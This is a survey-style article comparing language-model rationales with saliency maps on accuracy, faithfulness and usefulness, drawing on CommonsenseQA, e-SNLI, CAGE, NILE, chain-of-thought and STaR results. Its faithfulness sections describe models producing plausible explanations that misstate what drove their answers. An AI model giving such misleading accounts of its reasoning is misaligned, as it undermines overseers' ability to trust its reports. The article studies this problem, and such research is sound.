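# Model-Written Rationales and Saliency Explanations Compared on Answer Accuracy, Faithfulness and Usefulness

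## What is being compared, and the three questions to keep apart

A large language model takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next word, and builds its answer from those probabilities. The computation involves billions of numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from them. This is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the answer or debug the model. Researchers have two popular ways of dealing with it. They can have the model write a rationale, which is an explanation of its answer in ordinary language, or they can compute a saliency map (also called an attribution), which scores each part of the input by how much it affected the output.

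Comparing model-written rationales with saliency explanations involves three separate questions: whether the explanation raises the model's accuracy, whether it truthfully describes how the model got its answer, and whether it helps someone who is watching the model. Success on one guarantees little about the others.

Most of what follows uses one example from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. People are getting ready for a really long hike, and the question is what a man put the food in. The options are "recycling center", "house" and "backpack". Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, trained a language model on explanations that people had written for such questions. For this question, the model produced the rationale "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies". The rationale is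 true, supports the right option, and adds a fact about backpacks that is not in the question.

Someone could instead ask the model which words of the question mattered to its answer, and it might list "hike" and "food". These are named words, which papers call an extractive self-explanation. The list resembles a saliency map, but the model generates it as text, as it does a rationale, and the list need not match the computation behind the answer. A saliency map scores every word, including "the" and "his", using measurements on the model.

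### Where the scores come from

Occlusion is the simplest method: delete a word, run the model again, and record how far its output moves. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, write the score of a word w as

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

where x is the full input and f is the model's output as a number, for instance the probability it gives to the answer that needs explaining. Suppose a model gives "backpack" a probability of 0.90. All the numbers in this table are invented.

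| Deleted word | Probability of "backpack" | a(w) |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.90 | |
| hike | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| food | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| long | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| ready | 0.91 | −0.01 |

Shading each word of the question according to the right-hand column produces a saliency map. The negative score for "ready" means that the word counted very slightly against "backpack".

Even this simple recipe involves choices. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so for f they used a confidence figure that the model wrote out as a decimal. Deleting the word is also a choice, and it leaves "Getting ready for a really long, he put the food". The model's output may shift because the text is broken and not because "hike" is gone. Substituting a neutral word instead would give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the general point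 that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and says that papers ought to report them.

Occlusion also misses the combined effect of words. Suppose that deleting "hike" and "food" together lowers the probability by 0.60, to 0.30. Their separate scores add up to only 0.43. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which addresses this by deleting many random subsets of words. It then fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. The standard software uses 5,000 altered versions per explanation. Huang and colleagues, who had to query ChatGPT for each one, used an average of 183.

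SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added back. Suppose only "hike" and "food" are removed, and the rest of the question stays in place. Adding "hike" first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.82, a gain of 0.52; adding it after "food" raises it from 0.55 to 0.90, a gain of 0.35. The average is 0.435. The same calculation for "food" gives 0.165, so the two scores now add up to exactly 0.60, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only this averaging meets that requirement and two other reasonable ones. Exact scores can take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each extra word. A 16-word question has 65,536 subsets, so in practice everyone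 approximates the scores.

Several other methods look inside the model:

- The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as the input changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to make saliency maps of images; in text each token (a word or piece of a word) enters the model as a list of numbers, so *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) combines the gradients for that list into one score.
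- Input-times-gradient multiplies the gradient by the input itself. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes it as a simple alternative that performs better than the gradient alone.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for its answer and passes that score backwards through the network. In each layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) puts it, the contributions add up to the score for the prediction.
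- Attention weights govern how much the model draws on each position in the text while it processes another. They are cheap to obtain, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) warns that scores built on them do not directly measure the causal influence of the input on the output.

Sarpong and Commey explain that the plain gradient can be near zero wherever the output is locally flat, even for a word whose removal would change the prediction a lot. This may well happen when a model is already almost certain of "backpack". All four of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which the owner of a closed commercial model usually does not give. Occlusion, LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP need only inputs and outputs.

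Saliency methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six of them across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. So a result like "rationales beat saliency maps" is about the one saliency method and settings tested, and a reader should check both before drawing a broader conclusion.

### The order of explanation and answer

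A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the text before it. In explain-then-predict, the model writes the rationale first and then uses it as context for the answer, so the quality of the rationale may affect whether the model picks the right option. In predict-then-explain, also called post-hoc explanation, the model answers first, so the rationale cannot change the answer.

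Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built both versions for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their predict-then-explain system, a classifier chose the label and a second component wrote an explanation starting from that label. In their explain-then-predict system, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone, which was stricter than most later systems. Accuracy was 83.96% for predict-then-explain and between 81.5% and 82% for the two explain-then-predict variants, so writing the explanation first can lower accuracy. Rajani and colleagues gave the answering model the question as well as the rationale, so it could still answer correctly when the rationale was poor.

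The wording of a rationale doesn't show whether the model wrote it before or after it had the answer, so a reader has to look at the procedure. For the hike question, Rajani and colleagues also generated an explanation with the answer already supplied, and got "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies", which is nearly the same sentence the model wrote without the answer. They call the explain-first version "reasoning" and the answer-first version "rationalization", but a reader who has only the two outputs could not tell which is which.

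Although a rationale written after the answer cannot affect it, asking for one can, because the request is part of the prompt. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT label 100 movie reviews as positive or negative. It got 92% right when the prompt asked for the label and a confidence figure, 88% when the prompt also asked for an importance score for each word after the label, and 85% when the scores came before the label. The gap between 92% and 88% is only four reviews, which is weak evidence. Even so, measuring a rationale's effect on accuracy requires a control for the prompt's effect.

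This contrast doesn't apply to saliency maps. The occlusion formula needs f(x), so a map can be computed only after the model has produced its output. An ordinary saliency map therefore has no effect on accuracy, and it makes little sense to mark it down for that. It can change answers only if someone feeds it back to the model, as extra input or as a training signal. A study that credits saliency with better accuracy should report how it fed the map back.

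### Accuracy, faithfulness and usefulness

A model that always picks the last option would get the hike question right, because the last option is "backpack". Asked why, it might write that a backpack is a place to store food and supplies. This rationale is true and convincing, but it has nothing to do with how the model chose. If the options were reversed, an observer who believed the rationale would predict "backpack" again, but the model would pick "recycling center". An occlusion map over the words of the question would show scores near zero everywhere. This is a fairly good clue that those words did not affect the choice, even though the map looks useless as an explanation.

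Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what determined the answer. Usefulness depends on who is using the explanation and for what task, such as predicting the model's answers to other questions (simulatability) or noticing when the model is wrong. The silly model answers this question correctly, but its rationale is neither faithful nor useful.

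The rationale does have plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how convincing an explanation is to people. They object to treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Their main argument is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Asking volunteers to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, however the question is worded. So does scoring a saliency map by its overlap with words that people have highlighted. If a model relies on the wrong words, a faithful map of it ought to look strange, and this kind of test would penalise it.

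The confusion matters more for rationales than it did for older explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, point out that developers train language models on human writing and then tune them on human ratings. Both steps reward text that sounds right to people, and neither checks it against the model's own computation. They imagine a model that predicts epilepsy and explains itself by citing white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, when its prediction actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. A doctor reassured by the medical explanation has less reason to look further. This argument about incentives doesn't show that any given rationale is false, but it does mean that a rationale's fluency should not count as evidence that it is faithful.

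Usefulness and faithfulness are harder to separate, and the literature is less settled on how they relate. Jacovi and Goldberg give a contrived example in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. They note that any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, want researchers to evaluate whether explanations help people act, but hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The two positions are compatible if "useful" covers both spotting errors and fixing their cause, since the highlighting system helps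 only with the first.

Helping an observer predict the model's behaviour could count as either faithfulness or usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that explanations help other models predict a model's behaviour, and treats this as evidence of faithfulness. That reading has some merit, since an explanation with no connection to the model should not help much with new inputs. But an observer can also predict better because of hints that have little to do with how the model decided. It seems safer to record the gain as usefulness first and to argue separately about what caused it.

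Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model itself leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, which is also the more helpful question for a comparison.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both explanations should concern the same model. Researchers can't access the gradients of closed models, so they may compute the saliency map on a smaller open model and compare it with a rationale from a large closed one. Any difference could then come from the models rather than the types of explanation.

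The prompt has to match as well. Huang and colleagues treat one model under two prompts as two different models. To compare occlusion with word scores that ChatGPT had written before its answer, they ran every shortened review under the same long prompt that asks for the scores, then discarded the new scores. This is the right procedure, though wasteful, and they acknowledge that they could not follow it for prompts that asked only for a few top words. They also switched off random sampling. Where that is impossible, a single run is not enough, because identical inputs can yield different answers and explanations, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress.

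The amount of information is the hardest thing to equalise. When a test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important (an erasure test), each explanation should mark the same number of words, since deleting six will usually disturb a model more than deleting two. Huang and colleagues took about one word in five from every method for their comparison with short word lists. Rationales are harder to match because they can leak the answer. The one about the hike contains the word "backpack", so an observer can guess the model's answer from it without learning how the model decided. Highlights on "hike" and "food" don't give the same help. To control for leakage, an experimenter can show the answer to observers in both conditions, or test them on changed versions of the question where the old answer may no longer hold. Even then, the rationale can supply outside knowledge, such as what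 backpacks are for, which a saliency map can't contain because it only scores the question's words. Removing this knowledge would remove much of the reason for writing a rationale, so a study that leaves it in should at least give observers with the saliency map the same background facts, or report that it did not.

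## Training a model to write rationales and answer from them

In 2018 and 2019, researchers who wanted rationales from a language model first had to train one on thousands of explanations that people had written, and then train a model to use the rationales it produced. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing without such training, has since replaced most of these systems. The earlier experiments are still useful because researchers could remove or replace each part separately, which helped them find many of the ways rationales can appear to raise accuracy.

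### How CAGE works

Rajani and colleagues began by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to explain the answers to CommonsenseQA questions. Each worker saw the question, the options and the correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified this answer, and then wrote a short explanation. The web form rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or only copied the question or an option. The researchers later removed boilerplate, such as the remark that an option is the only obvious one, and had workers explain those questions again.

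The resulting dataset, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), covers two versions of CommonsenseQA. Version 1.0 has three options per question, with 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions. Version 1.11 has five options per question, with 9,741 training questions and 1,221 development questions. Researchers keep the development questions out of training and use them to compare systems.

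Only one worker explained each question in CoS-E, and some of the explanations are very bad. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, found a question about what a girl thought boys had, where the explanation for the answer "cooties" was "american horror comedy film directed". They had five raters judge each of 100 CoS-E explanations, and a majority of the five thought the explanation supported the answer in only 16% of cases. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, saw this noise in version 1.11 of the dataset but not in version 1.0.

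The question-answering system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), has two stages with a separate model in each.

1. The researchers fine-tune GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to write explanations. Its input is the question and the options, followed by the words "commonsense says". Its target is the human explanation e, and training maximises Σ log P(eᵢ | question, options, e₁ … eᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of each word of the explanation given everything before it. The input does not include the correct answer.
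2. GPT writes a rationale of up to 20 tokens for every training and development question. For the hike question, it wrote the sentence about a backpack being a place to store food and supplies.
3. The researchers join the question, the rationale and one option into a single text, and do this once per option. The hike question therefore yields three texts, ending in "recycling center", "house" and "backpack".
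4. BERT, a model that reads text but does not generate it, gives each of the three texts a score. Training teaches it to score the text with the correct option highest. For a new question, GPT writes the rationale and BERT picks the top-scoring option.

GPT is trained on rationales written by people who had seen the correct answer, but its own input never includes that answer. To produce similar rationales, it has to infer which option is right.

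### What the rationales did to accuracy

On the version 1.0 development questions, BERT got 63.8% right without explanations. It got 65.5% with the human explanations in training only, and 72.6% with GPT's rationales in both training and testing. Compared with BERT without explanations, the first gain is about 16 of the 950 questions and could easily be noise. The second is about 84 questions and is much less likely to be.

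Rajani and colleagues also reported 64.7% on the test set, ten points above the previous best of 54.8%. The earlier result came from GPT answering the questions directly, so some of the gain may come from using BERT to choose the answer rather than from the rationales. The development result is better evidence because both systems it compares use BERT.

The gain did not carry over to version 1.11. On that version's test set, BERT alone scored 56.7% and CAGE scored 55.7%. Using human explanations only during training still helped slightly, raising the score to 58.2%. The researchers also had the same GPT write rationales for two other multiple-choice tests, without training it on either, and then trained BERT with them. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG, which asks what happens next in a video, and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. These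 losses are small, but the results don't suggest that the rationales would help on other tests.

According to the error analysis on version 1.11, many of the errors arose in the second stage. In many of the failures, the rationale contained the right answer but BERT chose another option. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote that a dresser drawer is the only place for them, yet BERT did not choose "dresser drawers". BERT also often failed when two options were close in meaning, such as "forest" and "compost pile" for where to find the most leaves, although it had often answered the same question correctly with only three options. The researchers suspected that simply placing the rationale next to the question was too weak a way of getting BERT to use it.

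Their evidence on what the rationales contributed to version 1.0 is weaker. They argue that rationales help with longer questions, because the questions that BERT failed without them averaged 14 words and the ones that CAGE failed averaged 13, but that is a difference of only one word. The content of the rationales is better evidence. Only 43% of GPT's rationales named any of the options, and only 21% of those named the one BERT chose, so BERT was usually not just copying GPT's answer.

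The gain did not hold in a later experiment. Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5-Base both to write rationales and to answer questions. Without rationales, T5 answered 69.16% of the version 1.0 development questions correctly, already close to CAGE's best score. When the answering model received the question and a rationale from a separately trained explainer, accuracy dropped by 12.11 points on version 1.0 and 12.77 points on version 1.11.

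Whether generated rationales help or hurt probably depends on how the answering model learned to use them. In CAGE, BERT trained on GPT's rationales, including the bad ones. The T5 answering model trained on human explanations, which almost always favour the right option, so its training did not teach it to discount bad rationales. It presumably followed generated rationales even when they favoured the wrong option.

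### Highlighted words against sentences

CoS-E has both highlights and written explanations for the same questions, which allowed an early comparison of the two formats. Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the human explanations in both training and testing, either with the question or in place of it. All scores below are for the version 1.0 development questions.

| What BERT read besides the options | Accuracy |
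|---|---|
| Question | 63.8% |
| Highlighted words | 53.0% |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0% |
| Written explanation | 84.5% |
| Question and written explanation | 89.8% |
| Question and written explanation, using only explanations that share no word with any option | 67.6% |

The highlights add 6.2 points even though every highlighted word is already in the question, because they mark the relevant part for BERT. Written explanations add 26 points, so they clearly supply more information than which part of the question is relevant.

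Much of what the explanations supply may be the answer itself. The workers knew the correct option when they wrote, and 58% of their explanations contain it. When the researchers kept only explanations that shared no word with any option, the gain over the question alone shrank from 26 points to 3.8. Only 23% of the explanations passed this filter, which left BERT fewer to learn from, so the smaller gain doesn't cleanly measure how much explanations help without leakage. But it suggests that workers naming the answer contributed a lot to the 89.8% accuracy.

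Rajani and colleagues call this an unfair setting and present the scores as an upper bound. A real system has nobody who already knows the answer to explain it. The highlights have the same flaw, because workers chose them to justify an option they knew to be right. But highlights can reveal much less of the answer, so the comparison favours the written explanations. A later measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, is meant to separate this effect from real help to an observer. The highlights also came from people rather than a saliency method, so the 70.0% does not show how a saliency map would affect accuracy.

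Two smaller tests looked at how much the explanations influence a reader. In the first, the researchers wrote misleading versions of the explanations for 50 questions. One question asked what buying products can lead to if a couple is having financial issues, with the options "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". The original explanation was "being able to use", which only repeats an option; the misleading version was "buying more will alleviate stress". BERT's accuracy fell from 60% with the original explanations to 30% with the misleading ones, below the 50% it reached without explanations, so it was evidently using the text.

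The second test asked people to guess the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. With GPT's rationales, they picked the same option as the model 42% of the time. With human explanations, 52% of their guesses matched the option the explanation was written to support. The rate was also 42% for rationales GPT wrote when given the answer, so having the answer did not make GPT's rationales easier to guess from.

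BERT scored 84.5% using only the human explanations, far above the human guessers. It had trained on thousands of these explanations and could learn the workers' habits, while the guessers had no such training. The guessers may also have been careless, since the correct answer appears in 58% of the explanations and should be fairly easy to find. Either way, a model's score with explanations is a poor guide to how much a person would learn from them.

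### When explaining first costs accuracy

On natural language inference, Camburu and colleagues lost about two points of accuracy by having the model explain before it answered. Their answer-first system matched the 84.01% accuracy of a classifier that gave no explanations. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation below half a point, so the loss is probably real.

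The explain-first systems wrote better explanations. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test examples, counting only those where the label was right. They judged 34.68% correct for the answer-first system and 64.27% for the better explain-first one. But they had tuned the answer-first system only for its labels and the explain-first systems only for their explanations, so the systems differed in more than the order of writing.

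A network that read only the human explanations chose the correct label 96.83% of the time, compared with 84% for one that read the sentence pairs. The workers who wrote the explanations had seen the correct label, as in CoS-E, and the researchers had asked them for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair. The wording also tends to reveal the label. For example, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" almost certainly describes a pair where neither sentence settles whether the other is true. The two-stage model lost accuracy in the first stage, where it had to write an explanation for a label it did not know.

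Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, used this to object to explain-then-predict as a whole. They argue that the explainer must already have determined the label to write an explanation in that label's style, so the second network only has to recognise the style. Although the explanation is generated before the final answer, it is in effect a post-hoc justification.

NILE instead generates an explanation in support of each label. It uses three copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned only on human explanations for one label. Another model, RoBERTa, takes the sentence pair with each of the three explanations and scores the labels. The label with the highest score is the answer, and its explanation is the rationale. On the standard test set, two versions of NILE scored 90.73% and 90.91%, against 91.49% for a classifier given only the sentence pair and 86.22% for a rebuilt explain-then-predict system.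 The gap with the plain classifier was larger on MNLI, which draws on other kinds of writing and which none of the systems had trained on. NILE scored about 73% there, and the plain classifier scored 79.29%.

NILE's most useful methodological contribution is a test of whether the answering model uses the content of the explanations. In an early version, deleting the explanations cut accuracy from 91.6% to 33.8%, about chance. The three inputs differ only in their explanations, so RoBERTa cannot tell the labels apart without them, and the drop does not show that their content mattered. Kumar and Talukdar then replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair, and accuracy fell only to 88.1%. RoBERTa had been using the explanations as labels, recognising which one was written for entailment and then classifying the sentence pair from the pair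 alone.

They fixed this by adding mismatched explanations to the training data and teaching RoBERTa to score them below the genuine ones. The same swap then cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%. But they had trained for exactly this behaviour, and they acknowledge that the system may have found other shortcuts.

### One model for both jobs

Narang and colleagues used a single model, which is much simpler than CAGE's two. They put the word "explain" at the start of the input and trained T5 to write the answer, then the word "explanation", then the explanation. Without "explain" in the input, the same model gives only an answer. With only 100 of the human explanations from CoS-E, the model's accuracy and explanations were about as good as with all of them. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on e-SNLI (previous best 91.6%) and 82.7% on CommonsenseQA (previous best 83.7%).

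Those comparisons are between a very large model and other people's systems, so they don't show how explaining affected accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues controlled for this by training T5-Base in three ways. The two-model system in the last column is stricter than CAGE because its answering model sees the rationale and any answer options, but not the question or sentence pair.

| Task | Answer only | One model, answer then rationale | Two models, answer from rationale |
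|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA v1.0 | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
| CommonsenseQA v1.11 | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |

The single model lost four to six points on CommonsenseQA even though it wrote its answer before its rationale, so the loss must come from training, where the same parameters have to learn both to answer and to explain, and most of the words in the target belong to the explanation. There is almost no loss on e-SNLI, which has more than fifty times as many training examples.

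The kind of explanation can also matter. *e-QRAQ* (Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger, 2017) describes a network that answered questions about short stories in which some characters' names were hidden, and that could ask who those characters were. Training it to also list the possible answers did not change its accuracy, but training it to list which hidden names mattered slowed its learning roughly fourfold.

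Extra training on explanations can also help. *What-if I ask you to explain* (Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues, 2020) uses WIQA, a set of questions about how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph. For example, if coal becomes expensive, is there more electricity, less, or no difference? The paper's system, QUARTET, predicts the answer along with up to two sentences from the paragraph that link cause to effect, and marks whether each step increases or decreases. In the coal example, less coal burns, so it gives off less heat, and less electricity is produced. QUARTET scored 82.07%, against 75.19% for a BERT model that predicted only the answer. Most of the improvement was on questions where the change does not appear in the paragraph, for which the score rose from 53.56% to 65.65%.

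QUARTET's explanations are selections from a text plus a direction for each, so its results are not evidence about free-text rationales. A BERT variant that also output the explanation structure, but was trained only on whether the answer was right, scored 75.06%. Producing the structure therefore did not improve accuracy unless the model also learned from the human version of it. QUARTET also combined BERT's internal layers in a new way, which may account for some of the gain. Rajagopal and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 between answer accuracy and explanation accuracy across systems as further support. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their explanation score is an average of four parts, one of which is answer accuracy.

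### Learning to explain without human explanations

Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained a generator without human explanations. It reads the question without the options and writes a few words, and it is trained only on whether a second model then picks the right option. Because each word is either chosen or not, the training signal normally cannot reach the generator. They therefore passed the chosen words to the second model but used a smooth approximation of the choice to compute the generator's updates.

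If the second model is strong, it can ignore the generated words and answer from the question. At first it did, and its accuracy was 70.0% whether or not the words were blanked out. Latcinnik and Berant therefore trained a much weaker answering model alongside it. The weak model is not given the question and scores each option by the average similarity between the option's words and the generated words, so it can succeed only if the generated words are relevant. Trained this way, the strong model reached 70.9% on the development questions, and 60.7% with the generated words blanked out. An ordinary model with no generated text scored 71.0%.

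So the text influenced the answer but did not improve accuracy, though improving accuracy was not the aim. The text is also barely a rationale. For "what would use a musical instrument?", where the answer is "orchestra", the generator wrote "band concert orchestra music show", which reads like a list of guesses.

The lists still gave information about the model that its accuracy alone could not. For a question about what a hostess does with a smile, the generator wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", and the model then chose the correct answer, "welcome guests". The list suggests that the model confused a hostess with a waitress.

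### Choosing a design and checking the gain

Using two models makes the role of the rationale easier to test, because an experimenter can edit, swap or delete the text passed between them. It also takes twice the parameters, and errors in the rationale carry into the answer. Giving the second model the question as well reduces this harm, but the model may then not use the rationale even when it is good. An experimenter can't run the same tests on a single answer-first model, but such a model suits someone who wants readable explanations with little computation and doesn't need them to improve the answers.

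The model that writes the rationales must not see the correct answer to any question used to measure accuracy. If the answering model is trained on rationales whose writer knew the answer, it will rely on them too heavily, as the T5 answering model probably did. It is safest to train it on rationales produced the same way as those it will receive in use. CAGE mostly did this, but GPT had trained on human explanations for the same questions it then explained for BERT, so its rationales for those questions were probably better than its rationales for new ones. Splitting the training questions and having GPT explain only those it had not trained on would remove this mismatch.

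A gain in accuracy is believable if it survives comparison with the following:

- **The same answering model, trained from scratch without rationales.** Blanking out the rationale at test time isn't a substitute. On that comparison Latcinnik and Berant would have had a gain of ten points, when the true difference from an ordinary model was slightly negative.
- **The explainer's knowledge without its explanations.** CAGE put GPT and BERT together and compared them with BERT alone. GPT could be contributing facts that would help just as much in another form, so a fairer rival would combine the answers of the two models, or give BERT the option that GPT prefers in place of a rationale.
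- **Rationales from other questions.** If accuracy holds up when each rationale is swapped for one that supports the same label on a different example, the second model is using the style of the text and not its content. This is easy when the labels are fixed, as in natural language inference. In CommonsenseQA every question has its own options, and the closest equivalent is a rationale from a different question with the same correct answer, where one exists.
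- **Repeated training runs.** The gap between CAGE and plain BERT on version 1.11 was a single point, and a different random starting point could plausibly have reversed it.

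## Prompting a model to reason before it answers

By 2022, the largest language models could write a rationale after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, whereas CAGE had to be trained on thousands of human explanations. This made it much easier to measure how rationales affect accuracy, because researchers could keep the model and questions the same and change only what the prompt asked for.

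### The comparison and its controls

The basic experiment runs one model on the same questions in three conditions. In direct answering, the prompt contains a few example questions with their answers, and the model writes only an answer. The other two conditions add a rationale to each example, before the answer in explain-then-predict and after it in predict-then-explain, and the model writes its own rationale and answer in the same order.

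If explain-then-predict beats direct answering, the model's rationale may still not be the reason. Each of these controls removes a different alternative:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The model writes its rationale after the answer | The rationales in the prompt's examples helped by teaching the task, whatever the model then wrote |
| Meaningless filler takes the place of the rationale | The extra computation helped, whatever the words |
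| Direct answering gets an equal token budget | The same computing cost would have bought as much accuracy without a rationale |
| Several samples per question, and several sets of examples | One lucky run or one lucky prompt produced the gap |

Matching budgets is difficult when answers are short, because a model that samples a one-word answer 50 times will mostly give the same answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, suggest combining the answers from several prompts. They also recorded how early the answer appeared in each output, since a model may start reasoning even when the prompt asks it not to.

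### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote step-by-step solutions to eight maths problems by hand and put them in the prompt. They did the same with a few questions from other tests, including a CommonsenseQA question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are. In the rationale for that question, they wrote that the answer must be a place with a lot of people, and then ruled out the other options.

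The table shows accuracy when models answer directly, then when they reason first. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water.

| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% → 56.9% | 68.6% → 77.8% | 78.1% → 79.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% → 63.1% | 67.1% → 73.2% | 82.3% → 77.9% |
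| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% → 46.9% | 65.9% → 65.4% | 79.5% → 73.5% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% → 14.3% | 62.4% → 65.4% | 53.6% → 57.9% |

Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for every model. On CommonsenseQA, two models gained a little, and the two that were best at answering directly lost four to six points. The paper's main text charts commonsense results only for PaLM, and the losses appear in the appendix.

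How much reasoning helps depends largely on the number of steps a problem needs. Prompting GPT-3 to reason raised its accuracy on multi-step arithmetic problems from 33.8% to 91.7%, but lowered it from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step problems from the same collection. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters mostly did worse with reasoning, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues ran two of the controls on LaMDA. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, and in the other it wrote its reasoning after the answer. On GSM8K these scored 6.4% and 6.1%, about the same as direct answering at 6.5% and far below the 14.3% for reasoning first. On a task of judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, the dots scored 61.6% and reasoning afterwards scored 63.0%, against 59.5% for direct answering and 85.8% for reasoning first. So for these tasks,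 both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. However, the number of dots matched only the length of the equation needed to solve the problem, which is usually much shorter than a full chain of thought. Wei and colleagues also did not run these controls on CommonsenseQA.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested all three conditions on three tasks that involve reading rather than arithmetic. The first used invented passages in which the model had to link two sentences, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle." The second used HotpotQA questions, which require linking two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs added. The third was e-SNLI. Each test had 250 examples, and the scores are averages over three to five sets of prompt examples.

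| Model | Condition | Invented passages | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Direct answer | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| | Explanation first | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| | Explanation after | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Direct answer | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| | Explanation first | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| | Explanation after | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

InstructGPT's accuracy on e-SNLI fell 15 points when it explained before answering, a much larger drop than Camburu and colleagues saw with their trained systems. OPT and the original GPT-3, which were not specially trained on instructions, also lost accuracy on e-SNLI and on the invented passages when they explained first. The newer text-davinci-002 improved on every task, but Ye and Durrett could not say why, because OpenAI had not described how it differed from its predecessor.

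The results on the invented passages show why the explain-afterwards condition is worth running. text-davinci-002 gained 14.9 points when it explained before answering, but it also gained 9.1 points when it explained afterwards, too late to affect the answer. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from having explanations in the prompt. In *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?*, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) also put explanations after the answers in the prompt, and found that they helped large models but not small ones.

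### Training a model on its own successful rationales

Prompting with a few examples usually scored well below a model trained on the whole dataset. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, combined the two approaches without collecting any more human explanations. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated this loop:

1. GPT-J sees ten questions with rationales, and then writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
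2. The researchers keep the rationales that led to the correct answer and discard the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a rationale that leads there. They remove the hint before saving the result, as if the model had reasoned its way to the answer unaided.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on everything they kept. The new model then goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops improving.

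Their CommonsenseQA questions have five options, as in the version on which CAGE showed no gain.

| GPT-J on the CommonsenseQA development questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | 20.9% |
| Prompted, rationale first | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |

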